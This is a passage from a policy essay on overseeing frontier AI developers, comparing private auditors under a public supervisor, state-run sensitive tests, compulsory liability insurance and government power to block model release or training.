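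An AI auditor's work would also be harder to check than a chimney emissions reading, which a technician can verify by measuring again. The auditor has to judge whether safeguards are adequate and whether managers take warnings seriously, and two honest experts may disagree. Tests of what a model can do are easier to repeat, at least while the developer keeps the same version available.

The regulator in Gujarat could close plants, which gave them a reason to respond to honest reports. In Illinois, an honest audit could lead to a $1 million fine. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI auditors should not depend on developers for their income, but weak evidence that honest audits alone would make developers much safer. It also does not show how large either effect would be in AI.

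### Private auditors with a public supervisor

Many researchers accept the need for private auditors and want stronger rules for them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine a developer's whole organisation, including its security, internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second level soon.

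A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, would supervise the system. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Other safeguards include standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients.

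Staff of METR, Apollo and Fathom contributed to the paper, and all three organisations could gain work or influence from a larger auditing industry. The safeguards may still be sound, and several would limit what auditors can do. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so they recommend continuous monitoring as well as periodic reviews. This is a problem for the Illinois law, because a yearly audit could describe a model that the developer has since replaced.

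### Tests for the state to run

Some tests may be unsuitable for private companies to run. An evaluator needs specialist knowledge to judge whether a model helps people build a nuclear weapon, and some of that knowledge is secret. The test results could also be dangerous if they leaked. Hadfield and Clark note that a 2023 US executive order told the energy department to develop tests for threats including nuclear, chemical and biological ones, though the Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025.

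Under the federal discussion draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models, and licensed private auditors would check whether developers complied with the law. This division is sensible, but it would leave the center with some of the hardest and most expensive tests. Congress would have to account for this when comparing the center's costs with those of the private auditors.

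Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can recruit enough engineers or give them the freedom and incentives to invent new methods. This is a stronger reason not to rely on public bodies for everything than not to give them a few sensitive tests. A public tester also has a conflict of interest if its government wants domestic developers to stay ahead of China. It could still make private auditors more honest by repeating a random sample of their tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat.

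### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead of hiring certifiers. An auditor that approves a dangerous model may lose some reputation and future business, but an insurer that misjudges the danger has to pay for the damage. Insurers would therefore have a reason to inspect developers carefully and charge risky ones more.

Suppose an insurer covers a developer against an accident that would cost $1 billion, and a new safeguard would cut the yearly chance of that accident from 2% to 1%. The insurer's expected yearly payout would fall from $20 million to $10 million, so it could offer a discount of up to $10 million. If the developer could install the safeguard for $5 million, it would have good reason to do so even if no law required it.

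The incentive weakens when the damage could exceed what the insurer has to pay. If the accident would cost society $100 billion, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $1 billion a year, but the insurer still saves only $10 million. A safeguard costing $50 million would be well worth it for society, but no insurance discount would cover the cost. Insurers also need past claims to set prices, and AI catastrophes have too little history for that. Developers would still choose their insurers and could look for one that asked few questions, though that insurer would be risking its own money.

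Insurance is most promising for accidents that are common enough to price and small enough for insurers to cover. It depends on courts holding developers liable, so the liability protection in the first version of SB 813 would have undermined it. An insurer could also hire the auditor itself. Brundage and colleagues list insurers among the groups that need reliable audits, and want governments to settle whether policies may exclude AI risks.

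### Power to stop a model

None of the state laws lets an auditor or an official block a model because it failed an audit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. He compared advanced models to aeroplanes and proposed that qualified third parties test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

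Anthropic's own framework, published at the same time, would require developers to engage independent evaluators, who could publish their disagreements with a company's risk report. Governments would consider licensing evaluators, and would either fund them or arrange pooled funding so that no evaluator depended on one developer. This goes further than Anthropic's position in 2024, when it expected testing to become a legal requirement eventually but thought it was too early to say what the tests should be.

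In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei extended the proposal from release to training. He outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic could benefit from rules that smaller competitors struggle to meet, but a power to stop training would also threaten Anthropic's most valuable projects.

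Hadfield and Clark draw a warning about delegated oversight from aviation, the industry Amodei uses as a comparison. They cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, because the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing certify much of its own work and lacked the money to supervise it properly. A government that could block training would still need honest test results and enough experts to understand them. Developers would also have a far stronger reason to find a lenient auditor, because a bad report could stop a major training run, whereas under the Illinois law it may bring embarrassment and a small fine.
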